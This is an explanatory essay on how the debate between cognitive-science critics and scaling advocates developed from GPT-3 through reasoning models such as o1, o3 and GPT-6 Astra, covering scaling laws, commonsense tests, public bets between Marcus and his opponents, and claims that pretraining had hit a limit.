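# How the argument between cognitive science and scaling changed from GPT-3 to reasoning models

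## What were the two sides claiming when GPT-3 appeared in 2020?

The scaling debate is a dispute among AI researchers, psychologists and linguists about what machines still lack and how they will get it. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis argue that general learning methods will produce most or all of the missing abilities, given more data, more computing power and larger models. The cognitive-science critique is that such systems lack something human minds have, such as symbols, causal models or innate structure, and that engineers will have to add it. Both positions are older than today's language models, but the argument took its present form around GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020.

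GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It does this with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, change gradually during training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, OpenAI trained the network to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web.

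The new finding in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was that a user could teach GPT-3 a task after training by putting solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, without changing its parameters. In one task the model had to recover a word from a string with stray punctuation between the letters. It recovered about 8% of the words with an instruction alone, 45% with one example, and 67% with a hundred examples. It also solved every two-digit addition problem, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Memorization explains little of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and it struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

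Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", the method used to pretrain GPT-3, "is likely to hit limits". They suggested adding human feedback, images and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### The scaling law

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a bigger model would predict text better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token. When data was plentiful and training ran long enough, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

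$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, and it cancels out when one compares two models. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by 16%, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. Doubling the parameters cuts it by 5%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

These returns are small but steady. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, treats such curves as local empirical models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that later researchers fitted different coefficients and that the curve's form may change with architecture and size range. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own trends had to break down by around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

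More important for the debate, the law predicts only loss. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy, but an ability can depend on a few rare ones. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen compares a model that guesses "he" or "she" at random with one that always picks the right pronoun. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

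GPT-3's arithmetic shows the same gap between loss and ability. By the formula, going from OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version to the full model should lower loss by about 18%. Over that step, accuracy rose from about 50% to 100% on two-digit addition and from under 10% to 80% on three-digit addition. Nobody could have predicted those jumps from the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

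### The case for scaling

Branwen's essay gives a reason to expect lower loss to keep bringing new abilities. He calls it the pretraining thesis. What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and what they think other people believe. A model can improve quickly by learning letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words go together. The remaining errors are harder to remove, such as a character who dies and is alive ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in the freezer. Branwen argues that a model has to learn something about life, death and freezers to stop making these errors. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it matched that level on every text.

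This leads him to the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that if researchers find one architecture that scales and train ever larger versions of it, more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind. In the weak version, researchers must still discover the right algorithm for each part of a mind, although each part will then scale.

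Branwen had his own doubts about the thesis, which had long seemed to him something of a magic trick. There might not be enough of the necessary text, or models might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 swayed him because he had expected the gains to tail off near 100 billion parameters, and they had not. He answered "I don't know" to the question of what a further drop in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's abilities would appear. He had a trend that had continued through one more large increase in scale and a plausible account of why it mattered, which is weaker than a forecast. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalls that few people shared his excitement at the time and describes the GPT-3 paper's reception as "no fanfare and much scoffing".

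The historical argument came from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the domain into their programs, which helped until progress leveled off. More general methods, such as massive search in chess and statistical learning in speech recognition, then overtook those programs by using ever cheaper computing power. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", which directly opposes the cognitive scientists' program.

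Sutton's essay endorses search and learning in general, though people often cite it as an endorsement of language models. One of its examples is learning by self-play in Go, which uses no human text. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think that next-word prediction was the wrong thing to scale. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision systems keep some built-in structure in the form of convolution, which applies the same filter across an entire image. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much structure, and what kind, a "general" method may contain.

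### The critique

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, set out his objections in the magazine The Gradient four months before GPT-3 appeared. His essay, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), opens with a prediction about GPT-2 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things". Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old philosophical idea that a mind can begin as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. The model still lost track of simple situations after training on enormous amounts of data, so he counted it as accidental evidence against the blank slate and a sign that the field should invest in other approaches. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he objected that he had offered this as evidence and had never spoken of proof.

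Marcus's remedy, proposed in *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), was a hybrid system that would join learning to explicit knowledge and reasoning, with cognitive models at the center.

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues had provided part of the scientific background in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), which contrasted pattern recognition with model building. A person who meets a new device or game forms an idea of its parts and of what causes what, so they can learn from a few examples, explain what happened and imagine what would happen under other conditions. Lake and his colleagues wanted machines to have causal models, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. They argued that human-like learning uses such models but did not insist that all of this was innate,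 so a defender of scaling could reply that a large enough network might acquire them.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system that learns from form alone has no access to what speakers intend. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It does well at small talk, but when the other person is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are. If this argument works, no amount of additional text will help. Its weak point is the premise that patterns in text carry too little information about the world to recover meaning from them, which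 proponents of the pretraining thesis reject.

### The August 2020 tests

Within three months, Marcus tested the critique on GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common-sense reasoning. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. Each prompt described an everyday situation for GPT-3 to continue. Their article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) reported failures in biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning and in keeping track of objects and people.

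In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In a third, a lawyer's suit pants are stained but the lawyer owns a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

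*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full list of 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis rightly call these counts "essentially meaningless", because they wrote the items to be hard, first tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled well. Some items are also near duplicates. The tests show that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, but not how often it would make them in ordinary use.

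Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that a different wording often gets the right answer. When they recast the juice question as a multiple-choice item about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist would say this shows that the model has the knowledge and the first wording failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis answered that the user cannot know in advance which wording will work. They concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world", and that more data would make it more fluent without giving it trustworthy intelligence.

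The critics had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, and OpenAI partly acknowledged this in its own list of the model's weaknesses. But their explanation went further than their evidence. They wrote that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", which is hard to reconcile with its correct answers to three-digit sums that almost never appeared in the training text. Their forecast was also unsettled, because tests on one model could not show what the next would do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander went back to the prompts on which Marcus had shown models failing and argued that larger models keep fixing such errors.

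### Three claims in one argument

Much of the quarrel over these tests came from people using them to answer different questions. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker separated two of them in a 2022 letter, now on his website. The scientific question is whether humans think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether enlarging such models is the way to better AI, or whether they need different mechanisms, such as a knowledge database and explicit reasoning. Pinker thought the Marcus and Davis tests addressed the scientific question, for which strange errors are informative even if they are rare. He also cited other evidence, such as the fact that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of text, far more than children need.

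The engineering question itself contains two claims, which makes three in all:

- Human minds do not work like GPT-3.
- Useful AI needs built-in cognitive structure.
- Scaling pretraining alone will not reach general intelligence.

Human minds may work quite differently from GPT-3 even if useful AI needs no built-in cognitive structure. Pinker's comparison is the airplane, which flies without working like a bird. Conversely, even if human speech did depend on something like GPT-3, engineers might still have to build in explicit rules and records, because people want a machine to be more dependable than a person. Pretraining alone may also fall short of general intelligence even if no built-in structure is necessary, because the missing ingredient could be another kind of learning. Brown and colleagues leaned toward this view when they proposed reinforcement learning and human feedback. If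 useful AI does need built-in structure, then scaling pretraining without it cannot be enough, but a failure of pretraining would not by itself prove the advocates of symbols right.

In 2022 Marcus gave separate probabilities for two claims, 90% that AI needed a paradigm shift and 80% that it would need to manipulate symbols. Alexander gave 60% and 34%. Marcus allowed that he might be right about the need for a shift and wrong about which one. Pinker doubted that "general intelligence" meant anything definite, which would leave the claim about pretraining without a clear test.

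### What language researchers believed in 2022

Both camps tended to write as though scaling were the dominant view in the field. To check this, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They ran the survey in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT, and asked researchers for their own opinions and for a guess at what their colleagues would say.

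One statement in the survey was a strong form of the scaling hypothesis, that existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could become available this century, will be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did, the largest error on any question in the survey. They underestimated support for the rival view by 12 to 19 points on each of three questions. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, 51% thought the same of strong biases designed by experts, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science.

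The sample may not be representative. It had 327 qualifying respondents, about 5% of those eligible, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. The scaling statement was also extreme, since anyone who expected even one important problem to need a new technique had to reject it. Even so, 83% rejected that statement, while only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary. At least roughly a third of respondents therefore thought existing techniques would fall short but did not think the field needed explicit linguistic structure.

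## Which critics gave ground after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and did others move their goalposts?

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander accused Gary Marcus of something close to moving the goalposts. Moving the goalposts means replacing a stated test with a harder one after someone has passed it, without admitting that the first test counted. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks that it fails and says these tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones.

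As evidence, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts from Marcus's January 2020 essay, all of which GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. When asked how many trophies there are after someone adds one to two others, GPT-2 had answered five, and the newer model answered three. Alexander then took six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed in August 2020 and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6. It earned half a point on a prompt about a lawyer in a bathing suit, whom it now described as inappropriately dressed. Alexander argued that none of the published failures could be evidence of a permanent barrier if the next model or two removed them, though he did not say this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence.

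### What a retest can show

Marcus replied at once in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". He and Ernest Davis had complained about whole categories of failure, such as physical reasoning, and he asked whether anyone would seriously say that a model had solved one. He wrote that the goalposts were in *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis had sent to press in 2019 before they had heard of GPT-2. He also suspected that OpenAI might have added his published examples to its training data, but outsiders could not check this.

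Davis added the statistical objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the old model got right and the new model got wrong.

Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 60 of the same 100 prompts correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester retries only the 40 prompts the old model failed, the new model will get 60% of them right, or 24. It will also fail 40% of the 60 prompts the old model passed, which is another 24, but the tester never sees those failures. The new model therefore appears to have fixed more than half of the old model's mistakes, even though it is no better overall.

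Alexander's second comparison retested six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed. That model had passed about 45% of Marcus and Davis's tests, and a model with the same success rate and independent errors would get four or more of the six right about a quarter of the time. Six prompts are therefore weak evidence of progress, though somewhat better than this calculation suggests, because a prompt that one model fails is probably harder than average for the next. Davis ran the newer version on the full set, which is the right method. According to Marcus, Davis found fewer outright wacky answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had got worse, and a smaller overall gain than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

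Alexander partly controlled for the other problem, that the published examples might have been patched. In the GPT-2 comparison, he also tried a conceptually similar prompt of his own for each of Marcus's, and he reported that the newer model had not simply learned the published ones. His prompts also avoided the bias that Davis described, because nobody had selected them on the basis of an older model's failures. But he did not run GPT-2 on them, so they show roughly how well the newer model did but not how much it had improved.

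Marcus offered to bet that, if GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to it. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed. But he disputed the inference that such models lacked a world model, an internal representation of objects, causes and events that a system can use to predict and reason. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a world model too. He also complained that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that these models would never solve. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

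When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI's technical report gave its scores on entire benchmarks, not only on questions that earlier models had failed. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, up from GPT-3's 79.3%. On WinoGrande, where it has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%. These tests had been public for years, so some of the questions may have been in the training data, but patches for a few famous prompts are unlikely to explain gains this broad. OpenAI also warned in the report that GPT-4 still made up facts and made errors in reasoning. Alexander's prediction that the old mistakes would fade and Marcus's prediction that new ones would be easy to find were both correct.

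Alexander later turned the remaining disagreement into a question on the prediction market Manifold: *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* It resolves yes if Marcus or someone in his role finds three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. Tricks that resemble hacking do not count. Traders at one point put the chance of a yes at 43%.

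### The image bet

Alexander also had a $100 bet with a commenter called Vitor about compositionality in image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, drew the things a prompt named but combined them wrongly, so that an astronaut wore the lipstick meant for a fox. Alexander thought this problem would soon go away, while Vitor thought that solving it required a real internal world model.

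The bet used five prompts. One was for a library scene in the style of stained glass, with a raven on a woman's shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On June 1, 2025, the bettors would run each prompt ten times on the best image model available. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images matched every detail of the prompt. If the bettors disagreed, Gwern Branwen, who had written an essay arguing for scaling, would decide.

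Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had judged for himself that Google's Imagen succeeded on three of the five prompts. Because Imagen did not generate images of people, he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. After readers protested, Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his professional staff judge the images, and they passed one prompt of the five. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, Surge gave DALL-E 3 two out of five.

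Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports how the bet ended. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five prompts right on the first try, and Branwen ruled that Alexander had won. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he now thought had got some prompts right by coincidence. The model failed when he tried a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

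In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the conclusion he drew from it. Alexander's article opens by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus argued that five prompts that had been public for three years cannot show mastery. He asked the model that had won the bet for five figures on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

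The objection to the word "master" is fair, and Alexander had been more careful in 2022, when he said he was not claiming that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. Marcus's suggestion that the model may have memorized the prompts is weaker, because he reports that it also drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five. The improvement extended beyond those five scenes, though the model still failed when the prompt had enough parts.

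### From five criteria to ten tasks

Marcus had already set out his own tests. When Elon Musk forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029, and Musk would win if AI could do three of them. Musk never answered. In June 2024 Marcus added a condition, which he called a clarification, that one system had to do all three.

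In December 2024 Marcus made a different bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and say that four are within reach of ordinary adults, two take an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. The levels below follow the order of their list.

| Task in the 2024 bet | Level | On the 2022 list? |
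|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, its plot twists and its jokes | Ordinary adult | Yes, without the jokes |
| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | No |
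| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Most proficient | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Most proficient | No |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Most proficient | No |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient | Yes |

The list omits only one 2022 item, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four tasks are in the hardest group, so he needs at least two of them. One can be the proofs, but another must be a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery produced with little or no human involvement. In the 2022 version, the film, novel and proof tasks would have been enough. Brundage also accepted poor odds, since he pays $20,000 if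 he loses and Marcus pays $2,000 if he wins.

Few people could do any of the four hardest tasks, so a system could fail them all and still be as general as most humans. The tasks are a better test of a stronger claim of Musk's, that AI would soon be smarter than any one person, which Marcus had challenged in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Forecasters noticed the difference between the two lists. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, while forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

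The bet is still open. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction, made at the start of 2025, that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. On September 3, 2026, he called OpenAI's new model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

That now looks too strict for at least two of them. Proofs are the clearest case. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI used Astra to formalize and check a very hard new proof about the equations of fluid flow, although the bet's terms differ slightly, requiring 20 successes on 20 published papers from different areas. Answering questions about an unfamiliar novel is probably within reach too, and Metaculus forecasters had given that a 99% chance of happening before 2030. The evidence for video games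 is suggestive. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, but these are small puzzle worlds and the task covers almost any new game.

Law and code are less certain, because the terms allow no invented cases and no bugs. *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* mentions a lawyer who had found models unusable because they made things up, but who was won over by GPT-5.5 Pro. It also covers Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked into this claim and found some truth in it, but the prompt was thousands of lines long, far from a plain request by a non-expert.

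The result of the discovery task may depend on how the judges, who have broad discretion, interpret "little or no human involvement". After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stressed the months of guidance that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had given the model, whereas Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reported that Alpöge gave the model more of the credit.

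### Who changed position, and on what

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, changed his mind more publicly than any other critic. In his best-known book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. Chess programs proved him wrong. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" because he thought the model had no idea that it had no idea.

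A year later, after GPT-4, he told the podcast Getting2Alpha that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years, perhaps in twenty. One reason was that he had long held that thought depends on loops, while signals in these networks pass through the layers in one direction only. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of that, and called himself naive. He now accepted that such systems could go further than he had thought and, to some extent, that human minds are less mysterious. But he still had a low opinion of their writing. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he criticized an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote his book, which he found generic and false to what had happened.

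Noam Chomsky did not change his position. In March 2023 he and two co-authors, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull, argued in The New York Times that a child acquires a grammar from very little data, while ChatGPT needs enormous amounts and can predict but not explain. This is mainly a claim that human minds do not work like GPT-3, and better answers from a chatbot do little to refute it. But the article's claim that such programs learn languages humans can learn and languages they cannot "with equal facility" can be tested. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on scrambled versions of English, some with rules that depend on counting words, and found that the models learned them less well than real English. That is evidence against the claim as written, at least for small models, but it does not show that the models learn as children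 do.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi went much further in his paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language." Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, had argued that children could not learn syntax from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Piantadosi answered that language models have learned syntax, and a good deal of meaning, without such constraints built in. He also argued that the models are serious theories of language, and better than generative ones, because they make precise predictions about real sentences.

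Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that the puzzle was always how children learn language from so little data, and that a model which needs several orders of magnitude more does not solve it. Like Steven Pinker, they compared language models to airplanes, from which we learn little about how birds fly. Roni Katzir objected that the models do not distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones, which speakers do easily. These replies limit what Piantadosi can conclude about children, but language models still disprove the broader claim that nothing could learn syntax from text without an innate grammar.

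Marcus has conceded that the models improved but has not given up his main thesis. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI's Astra vindicated him, because ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had found it building compact symbolic descriptions of the environments it was exploring. In 2022 he had written that a big Transformer (the type of network behind GPT-3) would not create a theory of the world on its own and that language models needed to be combined with symbolic systems. Astra supports him if OpenAI's engineers built the symbols in, but if the model learned to do this in training, it did what defenders of scaling had said a network could do. Marcus himself complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, which is a reason not to call the result a vindication yet.

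### A test for goalpost-moving

We can sort most of these cases by asking whether the critic stated the criterion beforehand, whether they acknowledged when a system met it, and whether the new criterion is harder than the old one or only different.

Marcus did not move the goalposts on his 2020 prompts, since he never said that passing them would change his mind, and he admitted that models had got better at them. But his early position gave no point at which he would concede, because any imperfect system fails a standard of "lots of examples of failures," however much it improves. He fixed this in 2022 with a list that set a deadline and the number of tasks a system had to pass. The ten tasks of 2024 are harder, but he published them before anyone had met the first list, and Brundage agreed to them. Changes since then have gone both ways: the obituaries must now meet the standard of The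 New York Times, while the task on proofs has become easier. The real test of his good faith will come if a single system manages three of the original five tasks by 2029 while the bet on the ten is lost or undecided, because he should then acknowledge that the first list has been met, whatever happens with the second.

Defenders of scaling can also move the goalposts, by lowering the bar or by overstating what a pass means. In September 2022 Alexander graded his own test generously, then corrected the result after outsiders looked at it. In 2025 he somewhat overstated a pass by treating success on five prompts as mastery. Others have set no bar at all. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

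## Did scaling pretraining hit a limit, and whom did reasoning models prove right?

In 2020, scaling meant pretraining a larger network on more text. By the end of 2024, AI companies were also scaling reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, and people who argued about whether "scaling" had hit a limit often meant different things by the word.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, developers give a pretrained model problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in math and coding. The model writes out its steps for each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of steps that led to a right answer. Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers a question. A developer can increase it by letting the model write more steps, or by running the same question many times and choosing among the answers.

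OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes o1 as specially trained to emulate reasoning. GPT-4 could also work step by step if a user asked, but it had learned to do so mostly by imitating text.

OpenAI's results on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad show roughly how much reinforcement learning and extra inference-time compute each add. GPT-4o, the version of GPT-4 then in use, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The jump to 74% came mainly from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it taught the model to do. The gains above 74%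 came from inference-time compute alone.

### The claims of a limit

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, when the argument was still about pretraining. He wrote that getting better at predicting words is not the same as deep comprehension, and that the scaling laws were observations that "might not hold forever". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Two months later Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" and said it was all about scale now.

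Neither side's claims held up well. Marcus announced a wall in his essay's title, but GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 across the board a year later. If he meant only that the trend may end some day, his warning can't be proved wrong, because it gives no date. De Freitas declared the game over two years before o1 needed a new stage of training, although his list of things to work on did include innovative data and smarter memory.

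The claim that scaling had hit a limit came back in November 2024, this time from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman answered that "there is no wall". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, presented these signs as confirmation. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that scaling laws were not physical laws. He also pointed to Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of its predecessor but still produced a false report of an earthquake in Montana when he used it. Some of his other evidence, such as the failure of the Humane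 AI Pin, a wearable gadget, has little to do with pretraining.

The most telling comments came from Ilya Sutskever, whose faith in compute and data Marcus had set out to refute in 2020. Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, he said that pretraining as we know it would end. He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet".

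In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. It was not a reasoning model, so it is the closest there is to a public test of pretraining alone. On short factual questions it scored 62.5%, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On the olympiad qualifier it scored 36.7%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o in the same comparison and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, and withdrew the model from its service for developers within months.

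### Which limit?

These reports could mean that the scaling law broke, that the data ran out, or that the gains became too small for their cost.

If the scaling law had failed, loss would have stopped following the predicted curve as models grew. No company has published such a result. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The law never predicted large gains, so a disappointing model is not evidence against it.

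The worry about data has better support. Text was becoming a constraint in 2024, but its running out was still a forecast. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from their compute if they increase parameters and text in equal proportion. With a hundred times the compute, they would need ten times the text. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times what Meta used for its Llama 3 models that year, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also reuse the same text a few times with little loss, or train on text that models write.

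Cost is the limit on scaling pretraining that best fits the record. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, but on problems with checkable answers, a company could improve a model far more for the same money by using reinforcement learning.

This also explains how later reports that pretraining still brought gains can be true. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its improvement to better pretraining and better post-training. He said the jump from the previous version was as big as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Better pretraining can mean cleaner data or a better design as well as a larger model, and Google did not say how much each contributed. In the same month, Sutskever said the field was returning to an "age of research". He then clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements,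 but that something important would still be missing. His claim was milder than Marcus's, and milder than the headlines about a wall.

The newest evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is limited. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits big bets on pretraining along with reinforcement learning and alignment. It doesn't break down their contributions, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the progress came from pretraining.

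### What o3 did on ARC-AGI

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, had a more specific argument against pretraining. In 2019 he published the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, which measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet held that language models store millions of small programs learned from human text and fetch whichever one fits the prompt. On this view, they can become very skilled without being able to put together a new program for a new problem.

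The scores supported his view for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o, while a brute-force search through simple programs could reach about 50%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times the compute.

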